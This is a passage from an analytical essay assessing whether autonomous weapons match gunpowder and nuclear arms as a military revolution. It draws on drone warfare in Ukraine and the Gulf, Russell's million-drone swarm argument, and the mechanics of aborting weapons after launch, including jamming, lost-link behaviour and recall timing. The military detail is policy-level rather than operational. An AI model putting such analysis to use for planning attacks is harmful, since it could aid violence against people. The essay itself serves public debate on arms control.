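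The fourth premise began as Singer's point about who fights, which also applies to a drone with a pilot in Nevada. Heyns shifted it to who decides, and argued that autonomous weapons blur the distinction between a weapon and a warrior, which neither gunpowder nor the atomic bomb did. Lee's claim that killing happens "completely without human involvement" is too strong for any weapon that people program and launch. Heyns more carefully placed humans in a "wider loop", where they set the goals and activate the machine. The premise is easiest to defend as a claim about who chooses individual targets.

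The first four premises could all be true and show only that autonomous weapons are important. The claim of a third revolution therefore depends on the fifth premise, and on what counts as a match. By Krepinevich's standard, the weapons would have to multiply what an army can do, perhaps tenfold, and armies would have to find new ways to fight and organise. The first three premises are relevant to the gain in effectiveness, but neither letter discusses tactics or organisation. Knox and Murray's standard is higher, because states and societies would have to change too. By Singer's standard, it might be enough that a machine chooses whom to kill, since that raises a moral question that no earlier weapon raised in the same form.

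## Autonomous weapons compared with gunpowder and nuclear arms

Most of the recent evidence for a revolution in warfare comes from drones, but most drones are not autonomous weapons because they don't select their own targets. A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small aircraft that a pilot in video goggles steers into its target by remote control. Iran's Shahed-136 usually has no pilot, but it flies to a place that a planner chose before launch, as a cruise missile does. The cost of such drones and the number a country can build are still relevant to autonomous weapons, which could use the same airframes and explosives. The number of people they kill is much weaker evidence about autonomous weapons, because people chose the targets.

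### Larger forces without more soldiers

Drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel and cause over 80 per cent of enemy casualties, according to *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* by Zagorodnyuk (2026), Ukraine's defence minister in 2019 and 2020. On these figures, the average member of a drone unit inflicts at least 16 times as many casualties as the average soldier elsewhere. This comparison overstates the drone units' advantage, since many other soldiers drive lorries or treat the wounded, but it supports the premise that an army's strength can grow faster than its number of soldiers.

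Each FPV drone still needs a pilot to control it remotely. Shahed-type drones mostly do not, and Zagorodnyuk writes that Russia has recently launched almost a thousand in a night. These drones work against fixed targets such as power stations and air bases, but not against a lorry that will have moved within an hour.

The main thing autonomy would add is the ability to hunt a moving lorry without a pilot, because the drone could select its own targets. In the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Regulating the Third Revolution in Warfare*, Toby Walsh, an AI researcher who helped organise the 2015 open letter, expects one programmer to command hundreds or thousands of autonomous weapons. There is no public evidence of an army fighting moving targets on that scale. The premise is therefore already true of fixed targets, without autonomy, but remains a forecast for moving ones.

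One objection is that drones have only moved work from the front to the factory. The Australian Army Research Centre counts seven Ukrainian drone manufacturers in 2022 and more than 500 in 2025. But the premise is about the need for soldiers, not factory workers, and Zagorodnyuk says a shortage of infantry was one reason Ukraine turned to drones so quickly.

### Fighting faster than people can follow

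Ukraine's Delta system combines reports from drones, satellites, sound sensors and soldiers into a shared picture of the battlefield. Zagorodnyuk writes that data now moves fast enough to cut the time between finding a target and striking it to minutes, sometimes seconds. But people still choose the targets and fly most of the drones, so the fighting is not yet too fast for them to follow.

Movement on the ground in Ukraine has slowed. CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* describes vehicle movement within 15 kilometres of the front as "difficult to impossible". Russia has largely replaced big formations with assault groups of a handful of soldiers, because drones quickly find and hit anything larger. In contrast, Germany's combination of tanks, aircraft and radio in 1940 made movement faster.

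Weapon designs have changed quickly. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) tracks how many long-range drones Russia launched each week and how many Ukraine stopped. Ukraine expanded its fleet of interceptor drones in the spring, and by May these interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones. Russia then sent about 350 jet-powered drones in June and 1,500 in July, and the share Ukraine stopped fell again. Engineers and officers on both sides directed this contest, which took months.

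The founders who wrote to the UN in 2017 feared a war that escalates at machine speed. That is still a forecast, and the wars in Ukraine and the Gulf do not test it, because people there decide when to launch an attack.

### Cheap weapons that spread

Michael Horowitz argues that the world is in an era of "precise mass", meaning large numbers of cheap weapons with accurate guidance. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn put the price of a Shahed drone at $20,000 to $50,000 and that of an advanced Patriot interceptor at about $4 million. A defender who fires one Patriot at a $35,000 drone spends about 114 times as much as the attacker. Even the cheaper Coyote interceptor costs $125,000. Horowitz and Kahn write in Asia Times that people can sometimes build an FPV drone for a few hundred dollars from parts bought online.

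Ukraine's output rose about 900-fold, from about 5,000 drones in 2022 to 4.5 million FPV drones in 2025, according to the Australian Army Research Centre. Small Wars Journal puts the 2025 total at 4 million and reports a plan for 7 million in 2026. Russia aims to build up to 1,000 of its Shahed copies a day, while Lockheed produced about 600 Patriot interceptors in all of 2025.

The designs also spread quickly. Russia adopted the Shahed in 2022. The United States copied it and got its version through Pentagon procurement in 18 months. In March 2026 an Iran-backed militia flew FPV drones into a parked American helicopter and an air defence radar near Baghdad.

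The strongest objection to calling these weapons revolutionary is that defenders shoot down most of the long-range ones. Reuters (2026) collected figures from Gulf defence ministries in the first days of the Iran war, and Breaking Defense (2026) reported later figures from the United Arab Emirates. Harding (2026), in *Saudi Arabia shoots down 90 per cent of Houthi missiles*, drew on an intelligence assessment of a separate five-month barrage by Yemen's Houthi movement.

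| Defender | Attacks counted | Stopped | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, drones to 3 March 2026 | 812 | 755 | 93% |
| Qatar, drones to 3 March 2026 | 39 | 24 | 62% |
| UAE, drones to 8 March 2026 | 1,422 | 1,342 | 94% |
| Saudi Arabia, Houthi attacks over five months | 278 | 252 | 91% |

These figures come from the defenders' side, and the UAE appeared to publish less detail after the first ten days. Even if they are accurate, the small share of weapons that get through can do serious harm. *Iran fired over 7,000 missiles and drones at Gulf nations* (Kossaify, 2026) reports the total that the head of the Gulf Cooperation Council gave the UN in November. If defenders stopped 93 per cent of 7,000, about 490 got through. *Iranian drone that killed 6 soldiers in Kuwait evaded US defenses* (AP, 2026) reports that a single Shahed evaded American defences in Kuwait and killed six soldiers.

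Interception also uses up stocks. Turse (2026) reported in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* that by late July the United States was running short of interceptors while Iran attacked with a mix of drones and ballistic missiles. Reuters described the same shortage in August in *What is the Patriot missile system and why are supplies depleted worldwide?* (2026), when Ukraine and the Gulf were drawing on the same supply.

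None of this required a weapon that selects its own targets. Adding that ability might cost little, because software is almost free to copy once written. It would also help groups that lack the skilled pilots FPV drones still need. But size was an obstacle until recently. The World Economic Forum (2022) published an estimate that a fully autonomous quadcopter had to be about 50 centimetres across to carry its computer and battery, though special chips could shrink it to a few centimetres. Drones are cheap and have spread rapidly, and it is plausible to forecast the same for small autonomous weapons that work reliably.

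### Machines that choose whom to kill

Horowitz and Kahn attribute 60 to 70 per cent of front-line casualties in Ukraine to short-range one-way drones, while Zagorodnyuk's figure of over 80 per cent covers everything drone units do. Thomas (2026), in *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*, reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, another former defence minister, attributed over 95 per cent of battlefield strikes to drones. This figure does not contradict the others, because a strike may injure nobody. Rushton (2026), in *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*, gives the Ukrainian defence ministry's count for most of 2026, a belligerent's estimate of its enemy's losses.

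No published figure shows how many casualties came from strikes in which software chose the target, but the share is probably small. Zagorodnyuk, who supports the claim of a revolution in warfare, writes that fully autonomous weapons are "still immature" and that much of the intelligence behind drone warfare is human. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, calls the cheap drones that are changing these battlefields "semi-autonomous".

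Jamming is the best reason to expect the share to grow. Both sides can avoid it by controlling drones through fibre-optic cable, but the cable can break and limits an FPV drone to about 20 kilometres. When software only finishes the dive on a target the pilot has marked, the pilot still chooses the target. A drone that must search for a target beyond the reach of cable and radio has to choose one itself or return with its explosive unused. Zagorodnyuk also describes investment in target recognition and navigation without GPS as far larger than in earlier cycles of military innovation.

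If the decision to kill means choosing an individual target, it has already passed to machines with the Harpy and with ships' guns in automatic mode. The claim that machines will make this decision for most people killed in war is still a forecast.

### What the sceptics got right

In *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) tested three common claims about drones: that they favour the attacker, help weak armies against strong ones, and end close combat. They examined the wars in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh and rejected all three claims. The full-scale war in Ukraine had not yet produced much evidence.

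Nagorno-Karabakh was the hardest case for sceptics of a drone revolution, because many observers credited drones with Azerbaijan's victory in 2020. Azerbaijan used old Antonov biplanes, converted to fly by remote control, as bait. Armenian crews revealed the positions of their radars by switching them on to track the biplanes, and Azerbaijan then hit the radars with missiles and loitering munitions. Much of Armenia's equipment dated from the 1960s and 1970s, and the drones lost much of their advantage once Armenia fielded better jammers and missiles. Azerbaijan was also the stronger side and spent $2.2 billion on defence that year, against Armenia's $638 million. In the decisive battle, for the town of Shusha, fog prevented Azerbaijan from using drones against armoured vehicles, and about 400 of its special forces fought through the streets.

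The study focused on drones with a take-off weight above 600 kilograms, so it did not test FPV drones. Still, its first conclusion has held up well. Zagorodnyuk agrees that the current changes favour the defender, at least for now. The conclusion about weak armies looks less certain, since Iran has used cheap drones to strain the air defences of the United States and several rich neighbours. Close combat continues, but with much smaller groups.

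In Military Times (2023), Stephen Biddle, a professor at Columbia University, made a broader case for continuity in warfare. He did not think heavy tank losses showed that the tank was obsolete, because Britain had lost 98 per cent of its tanks in four days at Amiens in 1918 and few people had called the tank obsolete then. He estimated that Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. He saw a steady trend with no sudden break. Armies had adapted by spreading out, taking cover and hiding.

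Part of his evidence is now out of date, because he assumed that artillery caused 85 per cent of Russian casualties, and by 2026 drones had replaced it as the main cause. Such a large change in less than three years is hard to call slow. But by his measure of casualties per round, drones still do not look revolutionary. At the planned rate of 7 million a year, Ukraine would have built about 5.7 million drones by late October 2026. Dividing the ministry's 302,000 casualties by that number gives about five per hundred drones. The true rate for attack drones must be higher, because the total includes reconnaissance drones, interceptors and drones that were never used. On this rough estimate, drones changed the war mostly through their numbers and low price, and a single drone is not dramatically deadlier than a shell.

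Other sceptics offer explanations that would limit the lesson to the war in Ukraine. Pettyjohn (2024), in *Drones are Transforming the Battlefield in Ukraine But in an Evolutionary Fashion*, judged that drones would not determine who wins, and in October 2026 the two sides were still fighting. Salinas and LeVay (2026), in *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, suggest that drones may dominate because the armies manoeuvre badly, just as cavalry once dominated weak infantry. Evidence from the Iran war only partly answers these sceptics. Drones made up about 71 per cent of the recorded strikes in CSIS's *Unpacking Iran’s Drone Campaign in the Gulf*, but Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment (2026) thought conventional weapons dominated the war's early days.

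Zagorodnyuk makes a reasonable case that Ukraine, with its separate drone units and brigades that modify their own weapons, meets all four parts of Andrew Krepinevich's test for a military revolution. If Zagorodnyuk is right, this revolution depends mainly on cheap guidance and human pilots, so it would put drones on the historians' list but would not show that autonomous weapons belong there. Horowitz and Kahn themselves compare precise mass to the machine gun and the tank, which are more modest precedents than gunpowder and the atomic bomb.

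### The technologies side by side

Comparisons with gunpowder and nuclear arms usually group drones whose targets people choose with weapons that select their own, so the table below separates them.

| | Gunpowder | Nuclear arms | Cheap drones with human-chosen targets | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive power | A musket ball hit one person; cannon broke walls | About 15,000 tonnes of TNT at Hiroshima, far more later | Usually a few people or one vehicle | The same as a similar weapon without autonomy |
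| Cost | Cheap muskets, expensive cannon and fortresses | About $2 billion for the project that built the first bombs | A few hundred dollars to $50,000 | Uncertain; $20 to $50 is a forecast for the smallest |
| Materials and skills | Saltpetre, sulphur and charcoal; metal casting and drill | Enriched uranium or plutonium and a large industry | Commercial parts; skilled pilots for FPV drones | Similar parts, recognition software, fewer pilots |
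| Speed of change | More than three centuries | About 15 years | About three years in Ukraine | Slow since the 1940s |
| Tracing the attacker | Usually easy | Few suspects | Usually possible so far | Largely untested |
| Defences | New fortresses | No reliable defence; deterrence instead | Interceptors, jamming, nets | The same, but jamming the pilot's link does not help |
| Who decides | Commanders, gunners and soldiers | Heads of government | Planners and pilots | People set limits; software picks the target |

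Nuclear arms changed armed forces in about a twentieth of the time that gunpowder took, but they spread much less, and only nine countries have them eight decades later. Cheap drones have changed armies faster than either. Weapons that choose their own targets have existed since homing torpedoes under a broad definition, or since the Harpy under a narrower one, and they are still uncommon. So far, autonomy has been changing armed forces at a pace closer to gunpowder's.

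Kai-Fu Lee's claim that nobody could trace an autonomous attack, and that deterrence would therefore fail, is the least tested part of the comparison. Iran's drone attacks on the Gulf states in 2026 were easy to attribute because Iran was openly at war. A few dozen quadcopters launched from a van would be harder to trace. Building millions of them would require factories and large orders of chips and batteries, which intelligence services could look for. The claim is therefore stronger for assassinations than for attacks large enough to rival nuclear weapons.

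Nuclear and autonomous weapons both change who decides to use force. Nuclear arms moved the decision up to a few political leaders, because the consequences were too large to leave to officers. Autonomous weapons move the choice of each victim from a soldier to a program. Gunpowder didn't change who decides, but it let a soldier with a few weeks' training kill a knight who had trained since childhood. Cheap drones now do something similar to tank crews.

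### A million drones in a container

The main argument for comparing autonomous weapons with nuclear arms comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Russell, 2022) describes a hypothetical quadcopter, smaller than a tin of shoe polish, that carries three grams of explosive and kills a person at close range. A standard shipping container could hold a million of them, and because none needs a human supervisor, someone could launch them all at once. Russell calls them "cheap, selective, scalable weapons of mass destruction".

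The argument does not apply to every autonomous weapon. Russell told Breaking Defense that there are far cheaper ways to flatten a city than using tanks that cost $9 million each. Nobody can buy a million Phalanx guns or robotic submarines either, though these weapons may raise other problems.

Suppose *N* drones attack, defences stop a share *d*, and each drone that gets through kills one person with probability *r*. If no two drones choose the same victim, the expected number of deaths is *N* × (1 − *d*) × *r*. Synced (2017) quotes Russell's price of $20 to $50 per drone, so $35 is a fair middle value. Russell considers 80 per cent reliability militarily adequate. The table starts from his assumptions and varies them.

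| Assumptions for a million drones | Drones that get through | Deaths | Cost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| $35 each, 80% reliable, no defences | 1,000,000 | 800,000 | $44 |
| The same, but defences stop 94% | 60,000 | 48,000 | about $730 |
| Defences stop 94%, each drone costs $1,000, and only 10% of those that get through kill anyone | 60,000 | 6,000 | about $167,000 |
| $35 each, 80% reliable, defences can stop 10,000 drones in total | 990,000 | 792,000 | $44 |

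The 94 per cent comes from the UAE's record against Iranian drones. The $1,000 is Lee's price for a drone in a large swarm, and the 10 per cent is an arbitrary allowance for people who shut their windows or hide in cellars. These changes reduce the deaths by more than 99 per cent, so Russell's result depends heavily on his assumptions, though 6,000 deaths in one attack would still be a catastrophe.

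The last row of the table is more favourable to Russell's argument. The UAE dealt with 1,422 drones over nine days, or about 158 a day, using defences with a limited supply of ammunition. A million drones would exhaust such defences almost at once, whereas jamming, nets and locked doors can stop a certain share of drones however many arrive. In Popular Science's *What Might A Killerbot Arms Race Look Like?*, Russell expected people to invent countermeasures such as electromagnetic weapons or clouds of counter-drones. An electromagnetic weapon that disables every drone within its range would be much more effective against his swarm than any stock of missiles.

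Russell's remedy for unreliable drones is to send three instead of one. If each has an independent 80 per cent chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2 per cent. But failures are often not independent. A closed shutter that stops one drone will probably stop the next two, and drones running the same software will make many of the same mistakes. Sending three to each person also cuts the number of people the swarm can attack to a third.

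Drone size also limits how many fit in a container. A forty-foot container has a volume of about 67 cubic metres, so a million drones would each have a space about four centimetres on a side. Full autonomy still required quadcopters 50 centimetres across in 2022. If these were ten centimetres high, one container would hold about 2,700, and a million would fill some 370 containers. Very small drones also have small batteries, so somebody would have to bring the containers close to the city.

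A million drones no longer sounds like a fanciful number, though it did when Russell first presented the argument in 2015. Ukraine planned to build 7 million drones in 2026 while at war. If a million autonomous drones caused casualties at roughly the same rate as Ukraine's piloted ones, they would kill or wound about 50,000 people. That rate comes from attacks on soldiers who expect drones and dig in against them. It might be much higher for civilians caught by surprise.

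### What holds today and what is forecast

Only the premise that the weapons are cheap and spread is broadly true today, and it is true of drones whether or not they are autonomous. The premise that forces can grow without more soldiers holds against fixed targets. Machines already choose individual targets in a few kinds of weapon, mostly defensive ones. War too fast for people to follow is still a forecast. If most of the effects so far come from remote control and programmed flight, autonomy cannot yet be said to match gunpowder and nuclear arms.

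The comparison with nuclear arms fails on destructive power. Russell gives the warhead of the later Harpy as 51 pounds, about 23 kilograms, so matching the explosive power of the Hiroshima bomb would take some 650,000 of them. The million quadcopters in his own example would carry three tonnes of explosive in total, a five-thousandth of that bomb's yield, so they would have to kill by accuracy. The comparison also fails on defences, since no country could tolerate 26 nuclear warheads getting through, as Saudi Arabia could with the 26 Houthi attacks that did.

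The comparison with nuclear arms may hold in one respect. A handful of people can order the destruction of a city with nuclear weapons, whereas anyone who wanted to kill that many people with muskets or piloted drones would need thousands of others to obey. Walsh writes that anyone who wanted to do great harm once had to persuade an army to follow orders. A working swarm of autonomous weapons would remove most of that obstacle. Some people would still have to build, program and transport the drones, and they might refuse, but there would be far fewer of them and none would have to face a victim.

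Russell adds two ways in which autonomous weapons are worse than nuclear ones. A swarm could pick out victims by age, sex or ethnic group. Its users could also go from ten deaths to a hundred thousand without crossing any obvious threshold, while even the smallest nuclear explosion would break a taboo.

Autonomous weapons may resemble biological weapons more closely than nuclear arms. Russell recalls that American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap and widespread once perfected. Richard Nixon renounced them in 1969 because he was convinced they would make the United States less secure. Like small autonomous weapons, they threatened to give many countries and groups a power to kill that only a few rich states then had.

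## What it means that an attack cannot be halted

A weapon is in irreversible operation when the people who activated it can no longer stop or recall it. This can change during a flight. A drone can enter this condition when it flies behind a hill that blocks its radio, and leave it on the other side. Being able to recall a weapon matters because a swarm launched by mistake would do far less harm if its owners could call it back.

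People also call two other things irreversible. One is the victim's death, which is the reason for wanting to halt a mistaken attack in time, but a death caused by a rifle is just as irreversible. The other is the spread of a technology. Governments cannot withdraw designs and software once they are in circulation, which is what the signatories of the 2015 open letter feared when they wrote about black markets. How widely a weapon has spread does not determine whether its attacks can be halted, since one held by every army could have an excellent abort command and one held by a single country could be impossible to stop. Export controls might slow the spread, but they would not help a crew recall its drone.

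### Shells and missiles cannot be recalled either

Nobody can recall a bullet or an artillery shell. According to an article in War on the Rocks, the phrase "in the loop" falsely implies continuous human oversight, which even existing conventional weapons lack. Nuclear missiles are the extreme case. Allen and Levin (2024) write in *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* that a land-based American missile would take about thirty minutes to reach Russia, and that nobody could recall or deactivate it on the way.

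The objection is correct but incomplete. Weapons that cannot be halted once launched are much older than autonomous weapons, and the most destructive of them fly to targets that people chose. Ordinary missiles can also cause a crisis because they cannot be halted. Inkstick's *Can You Hack a Nuke?* recounts how an unarmed Indian missile, launched by accident, crossed into Pakistan and flew on for several minutes before it crashed near the town of Mian Channu. Pakistan scrambled jets, not knowing whether the missile carried a nuclear warhead.

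The usual reply is that a human has chosen the target of a shell or missile by the time it is launched, whereas an autonomous weapon may choose its target after the last human decision. Nobody can stop a shell once it has been fired, but the gunner has already decided what it should hit. A Harpy selects a particular radar after its crew has launched it, and nobody can veto that choice.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares the HARM missile with the Harpy, which could use the same radar seeker. Suppose a fault makes the seeker mistake a civilian radar for an enemy one. A HARM will hit the civilian radar only if that radar is in view during the short time the seeker is on. A Harpy searches a wide area for hours, so it is much more likely to come across one. Each weapon can destroy only one target, and after a mistaken strike the crew can stop launching more, but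 they may be unable to recall the Harpies already in the air.

The difference is therefore real, but the reply makes fixed targets sound safer than they are. The value of a recall depends on how much people can learn between launch and strike. They can learn almost nothing while a shell flies for thirty seconds, but thirty minutes is enough to discover that a nuclear attack was a mistake. Allen and Levin recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged correctly that a satellite warning of American missiles was false. Had the Soviet Union retaliated, they write, Petrov's superiors would have realised their mistake within minutes and been unable to do anything about it. A loitering munition flies for a long time and its target is not fixed at launch, so its crew may learn a great deal during the flight without being able to act on it.

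### Why nobody stops the attack

The simplest reason an attack cannot be halted is that the weapon's designers built in no abort command, as with the original Harpy. They may have wanted to save weight and money, or to keep the enemy from using the command. Engineers can usually identify this cause by examining the weapon before launch, but they cannot identify most other causes that way.

A weapon with an abort command can lose its link through enemy jamming, but also through terrain or a broken radio. Defense One (2015) points out that communication is inherently difficult under water, so an armed robotic submarine might be out of contact for much of its patrol.

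Sometimes the link works, but nobody sees a reason to use it. Scharre gives the example of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, where a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Its indicator light had failed too, and the operators took two hours and twenty minutes to find the problem. Software can hide an error in a similar way. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will give confident but wrong answers in another. A supervisor who sees only the confident answer has little reason to halt the attack.

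In other cases the supervisor notices the error but has too little time to intervene. Scharre compares this to a self-driving car in dense traffic at highway speed. Letting an inattentive passenger grab the wheel, he writes, is "merely the illusion of control". The wheel could be useful, however, in a slow car with an alert driver.

A supervisor who could stop one weapon may be unable to stop many. If forty drones go wrong together and each needs its own command, the operator may stop only the first few before the others strike. Weapons that run identical software are more likely to fail together. Eight American F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. Scharre argues that thousands of soldiers, by contrast, are extremely unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way at the same time. Networks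 also make an attack harder to halt. Aurel Sari observed in EJIL: Talk! that the part of a network that carries out a strike can change with circumstances, and an abort command has to reach whichever weapon is about to fire.

Finally, the weapon may receive the command to stop but malfunction and ignore it. Scharre likens such a weapon to a mad guard dog that no longer responds to commands. Even if the weapon never fires again, its own side would have to keep out of the area, as if somebody had mined it by accident.

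The causes of failure are not independent. The Department of Defense lists jamming, spoofing (feeding a system false signals) and decoys among them, and an enemy can use all three together. Suppose a weapon picks a wrong target on one flight in a hundred and loses its link to the crew on one flight in ten. If the two events were unrelated, both would happen on one flight in a thousand. But if electronic attack caused every wrong choice and also cut the link each time, both would happen on one flight in a hundred, and the crew could never use the link to stop an attack on a wrong target.

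### What a weapon does on a lost link

Engineers have to decide before launch what the weapon will do if its link fails. There are four basic options.

| Behaviour | Effect on the attack | Drawback for the army |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | It goes ahead, and nobody can stop it | The weapon may hit something the operator would have spared |
| Circle | It waits for the link to return | The weapon burns fuel and is exposed to enemy fire |
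| Return | It ends, at least for that flight | Jamming is enough to prevent the attack |
| Self-destruct | It ends for good | The army loses the weapon, and debris falls somewhere |

Losing the radio link makes an attack unstoppable only if the weapon keeps attacking without it. Engineers can build a drone that attacks unless it receives an order to stop, or one that needs new permission every few seconds and breaks off the attack if none arrives. An operator can abort either drone's attack while the radio works, so a demonstration with a working link would not reveal the difference.

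Jamming gives armies a reason to program drones to continue an attack after losing their communication link. Suppose an army launches 100 drones and jamming cuts the links of 70 before they strike. If drones return or destroy themselves when they lose the link, only 30 attack. At that rate, the army would have to launch about 333 drones to get 100 attacks, compared with 100 if the drones continued. If jammers turned back 70 per cent of drones, the enemy would also have good reason to buy more jammers.

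Ukraine already uses a mild form of "continue". *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, published by Euromaidan Press, describes a drone that lost its signal several times on the way. Drones of this type can guide themselves over the final stretch to a locked target, so if a pilot chose the target, losing the link removes only the chance to abort.

An article from the Modern War Institute suggests giving drones a version of "commander's intent", the US Army's practice of telling subordinates the goal and key tasks so that they can carry on if they lose contact with headquarters. Army Recognition's *U.S. Reveals Jackal Missile as an Autonomous Strike Weapon* describes an American loitering missile, designed for use under jamming, that can recognize targets automatically and switch tasks without continuous human control. Staying in contact with a weapon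 can also endanger the person controlling it. According to The War Zone's *Drone Warfare’s Terrifying AI-Enabled Next Step Is Imminent*, missiles that a human can control after launch mostly need an aircraft within line of sight during the attack. It adds that newer missiles can pick out their targets in conditions that would have made older ones abort or miss. As accuracy improves, fewer attacks will therefore be stopped by the missile's own limitations.

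The American directive requires a weapon to end an engagement or request operator input if it cannot stay within the intended time, area and other constraints. A weapon without a link cannot request input, so it would have to end the engagement if it could not keep to those constraints. Losing the link does not necessarily breach them, so a drone still within its area and time limit may continue unless the commander has made contact with the operator a condition of the attack.

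Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes a middle course in a Modern War Institute article. A drone that lost its link would give up its permission to attack but could still navigate, track a target, relay data or fly home. He acknowledges the objection that an enemy who knew this would jam continuously and create a sanctuary. He replies that enemies jam anyway, and that leaving the drone's full authority in place "simply converts uncertainty into permission".

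This is a good argument about safety, but the military disadvantage remains. A drone that can only watch a column of tanks does not stop it, and the tanks are safe from the drone for as long as the jamming lasts. Oktenli seems to recognise this, because he would allow attacks on some classes of target to go ahead if several independent on-board sensors supported them. That exception is a stricter form of "continue". Armies under heavy jamming would probably use it often, so its details matter more than the general rule.

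He also warns that if one clean signal from a briefly restored link is enough to renew a drone's permission to attack, an enemy could jam in bursts to manipulate when the drone is free to fire. He would withdraw permission at once and restore it only after the evidence had stayed good for some time.

### The abort channel as a weakness

A command that stops a weapon is also useful to the enemy. Allen and Levin explain that this is why launched nuclear missiles have no recall. During flight tests, American missiles usually carried explosives that a controller could set off by radio if they went off course. The US Strategic Air Command refused to fit these explosives to operational missiles because it feared that the Soviet Union might find a way to destroy all the missiles in flight.

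The refusal was hard to reconcile with a 1971 agreement between the two countries. Frankel (1990), in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*, notes that it required a country whose nuclear weapon was involved in an accident to make every effort to render it harmless or destroy it. Almost twenty years later, he found no American system for doing so and no official study of one. He argued that secret codes could make it practically impossible for an enemy to guess the destruct command, but he could not rule out spying. He quoted McGeorge Bundy, once President Kennedy's national security adviser: "The President would want to be told that there is no risk." Allen and Levin think security technology has improved so much since then that the fear of an enemy using the command no longer justifies the policy.

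The fear that an enemy could falsely abort an attack is weaker still for a single drone, because the enemy would prevent only one attack, whereas aborting a country's nuclear missiles would disarm it. The fear is stronger if one command can stop ten thousand drones. Giving each drone its own code would limit the damage from a stolen code, but stopping all of them in an emergency would take longer.

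Allen and Levin propose a one-way link, which carries the abort command to the missile and nothing back. That leaves the enemy less to interfere with. A one-way link works for a nuclear missile because people on the ground would learn of the reason to abort, such as a false warning. For a drone, the reason is often visible only through its own camera, so the crew also needs a link back from the drone.

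### The last moment of recall

The last moment of recall is the latest time at which an abort command can still prevent the strike. People have to notice the problem and decide to abort before then, because the command needs time to travel and the weapon needs time to turn away or disarm. An abort works only if

*notice* + *decide* + *transmit* + *act* < *time left before the strike*

The time left runs from the moment when something first shows that the attack should stop.

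The following numbers are illustrative. A drone flies toward its target at 100 kilometres per hour, or 27.8 metres per second. A bus stops beside the target. The supervisor takes 8 seconds to notice the bus and 5 to decide, the command takes 1 second to arrive, and the drone takes 2 to turn away. The whole response takes 16 seconds.

If the drone is 500 metres away when the bus stops, it has 18 seconds left, and the abort succeeds with 2 seconds to spare. If it is 300 metres away, it has about 11 seconds left, and the abort fails because the supervisor needs 13 seconds to notice the bus and decide. A faster radio would make little difference in that case. The last moment of recall is 3 seconds before the strike in both cases, because transmitting the order and turning the drone take that long.

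At higher speeds, the problem has to appear much further from the target for the same response to succeed.

| Speed | Distance covered in 16 seconds |
|---|---|
| 100 km/h, as in the example | 444 metres |
| 185 km/h, the Harpy's top speed | 822 metres |
| 1,200 km/h, about the speed of sound | 5.3 kilometres |

Real response times vary, so an average can be misleading. Suppose the response takes anywhere from 10 to 22 seconds, with every value equally likely. The average is still 16 seconds, but the abort from 500 metres now succeeds only two times in three, and the abort from 300 metres about once in fifteen. Jamming that blocks the radio for ten seconds at a time can also delay a command by that long. The whole response can then take 26 seconds, which is too long for either abort to succeed.

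Manufacturers can truthfully advertise that an attack can be called off very late, as with the Harop, whose operator can abort until a few seconds before impact. That limit reflects the radio and the airframe, but excludes the time a person needs to notice a problem and decide to abort, which is most of the total time in the example.

The same arithmetic applies to the nuclear missiles that Allen and Levin want to make recallable. In the last minute or so of flight, hot gas around the warhead blocks radio signals until just before detonation, so in practice a missile could be recalled only until about a minute before it detonates. Frankel considered destroying a missile much earlier, while its engines were still burning. He judged it unsafe to rely on this alone, because detecting the launch and deciding that nobody had authorised it could easily take longer than the engines burn, which Allen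 and Levin put at about five minutes.

An army can gain time by making the weapon slower or by having it circle once before it dives. Either change also gives the target more time to escape or shoot back, so commanders will be reluctant to ask for it.

### Strikes made before a halt

Many weapons strike more than once, and for these the important question is how much they do before somebody stops them. If a weapon keeps attacking at a steady rate, then

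*strikes before the halt* = *strike rate* × *delay*

A gun that engages a new target every 4 seconds makes 4 strikes during a 16-second delay. A swarm making 30 strikes a minute will make 60 if its supervisors need two minutes to realise that something is wrong. Halving either the delay or the rate halves the number of strikes.

Scharre defines a weapon's damage potential as the damage the weapon could do before anyone corrects it. This depends on how hazardous each strike is, how fast the strikes follow each other, how long the correction takes, how far the weapon can travel and how much ammunition it carries, which sets an upper limit on the damage. He asks armies to add this up over every weapon of the same type in use, since they may all share the same fault.

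By this measure, a reusable drone can be worse than a Harpy with the same seeker. Scharre imagines a radar-hunting aircraft that stays up for 8 to 24 hours and carries several missiles. If it selects targets by itself and starts choosing the wrong ones, it can keep firing until it runs out of missiles. If a person has to approve each target, that person can stop the attacks after the first bad strike.

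If drones cannot be recalled, the delay in stopping an attack includes their flight time. Suppose a battery launches one Harpy a minute from its stock of 54, each drone flies for half an hour before it finds a radar, and all of them share a fault that leads them to civilian radars. The first drone strikes after 30 minutes, and the crew learns of the error 10 minutes later. By then the crew has launched 40 drones, of which about ten have struck and about thirty are still in the air and cannot be recalled. Stopping the launches spares only the 14 radars that the remaining drones would have hit.

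The directive describes a supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Some damage may therefore occur before the attack stops. To decide in advance how much is acceptable, a commander needs estimates of both the strike rate and the delay in halting the attack. The December 2025 draft by the GGE on LAWS included limits on a weapon's flight time or number of strikes, which reduce the damage even when no abort command gets through.

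### A soldier who surrenders after launch

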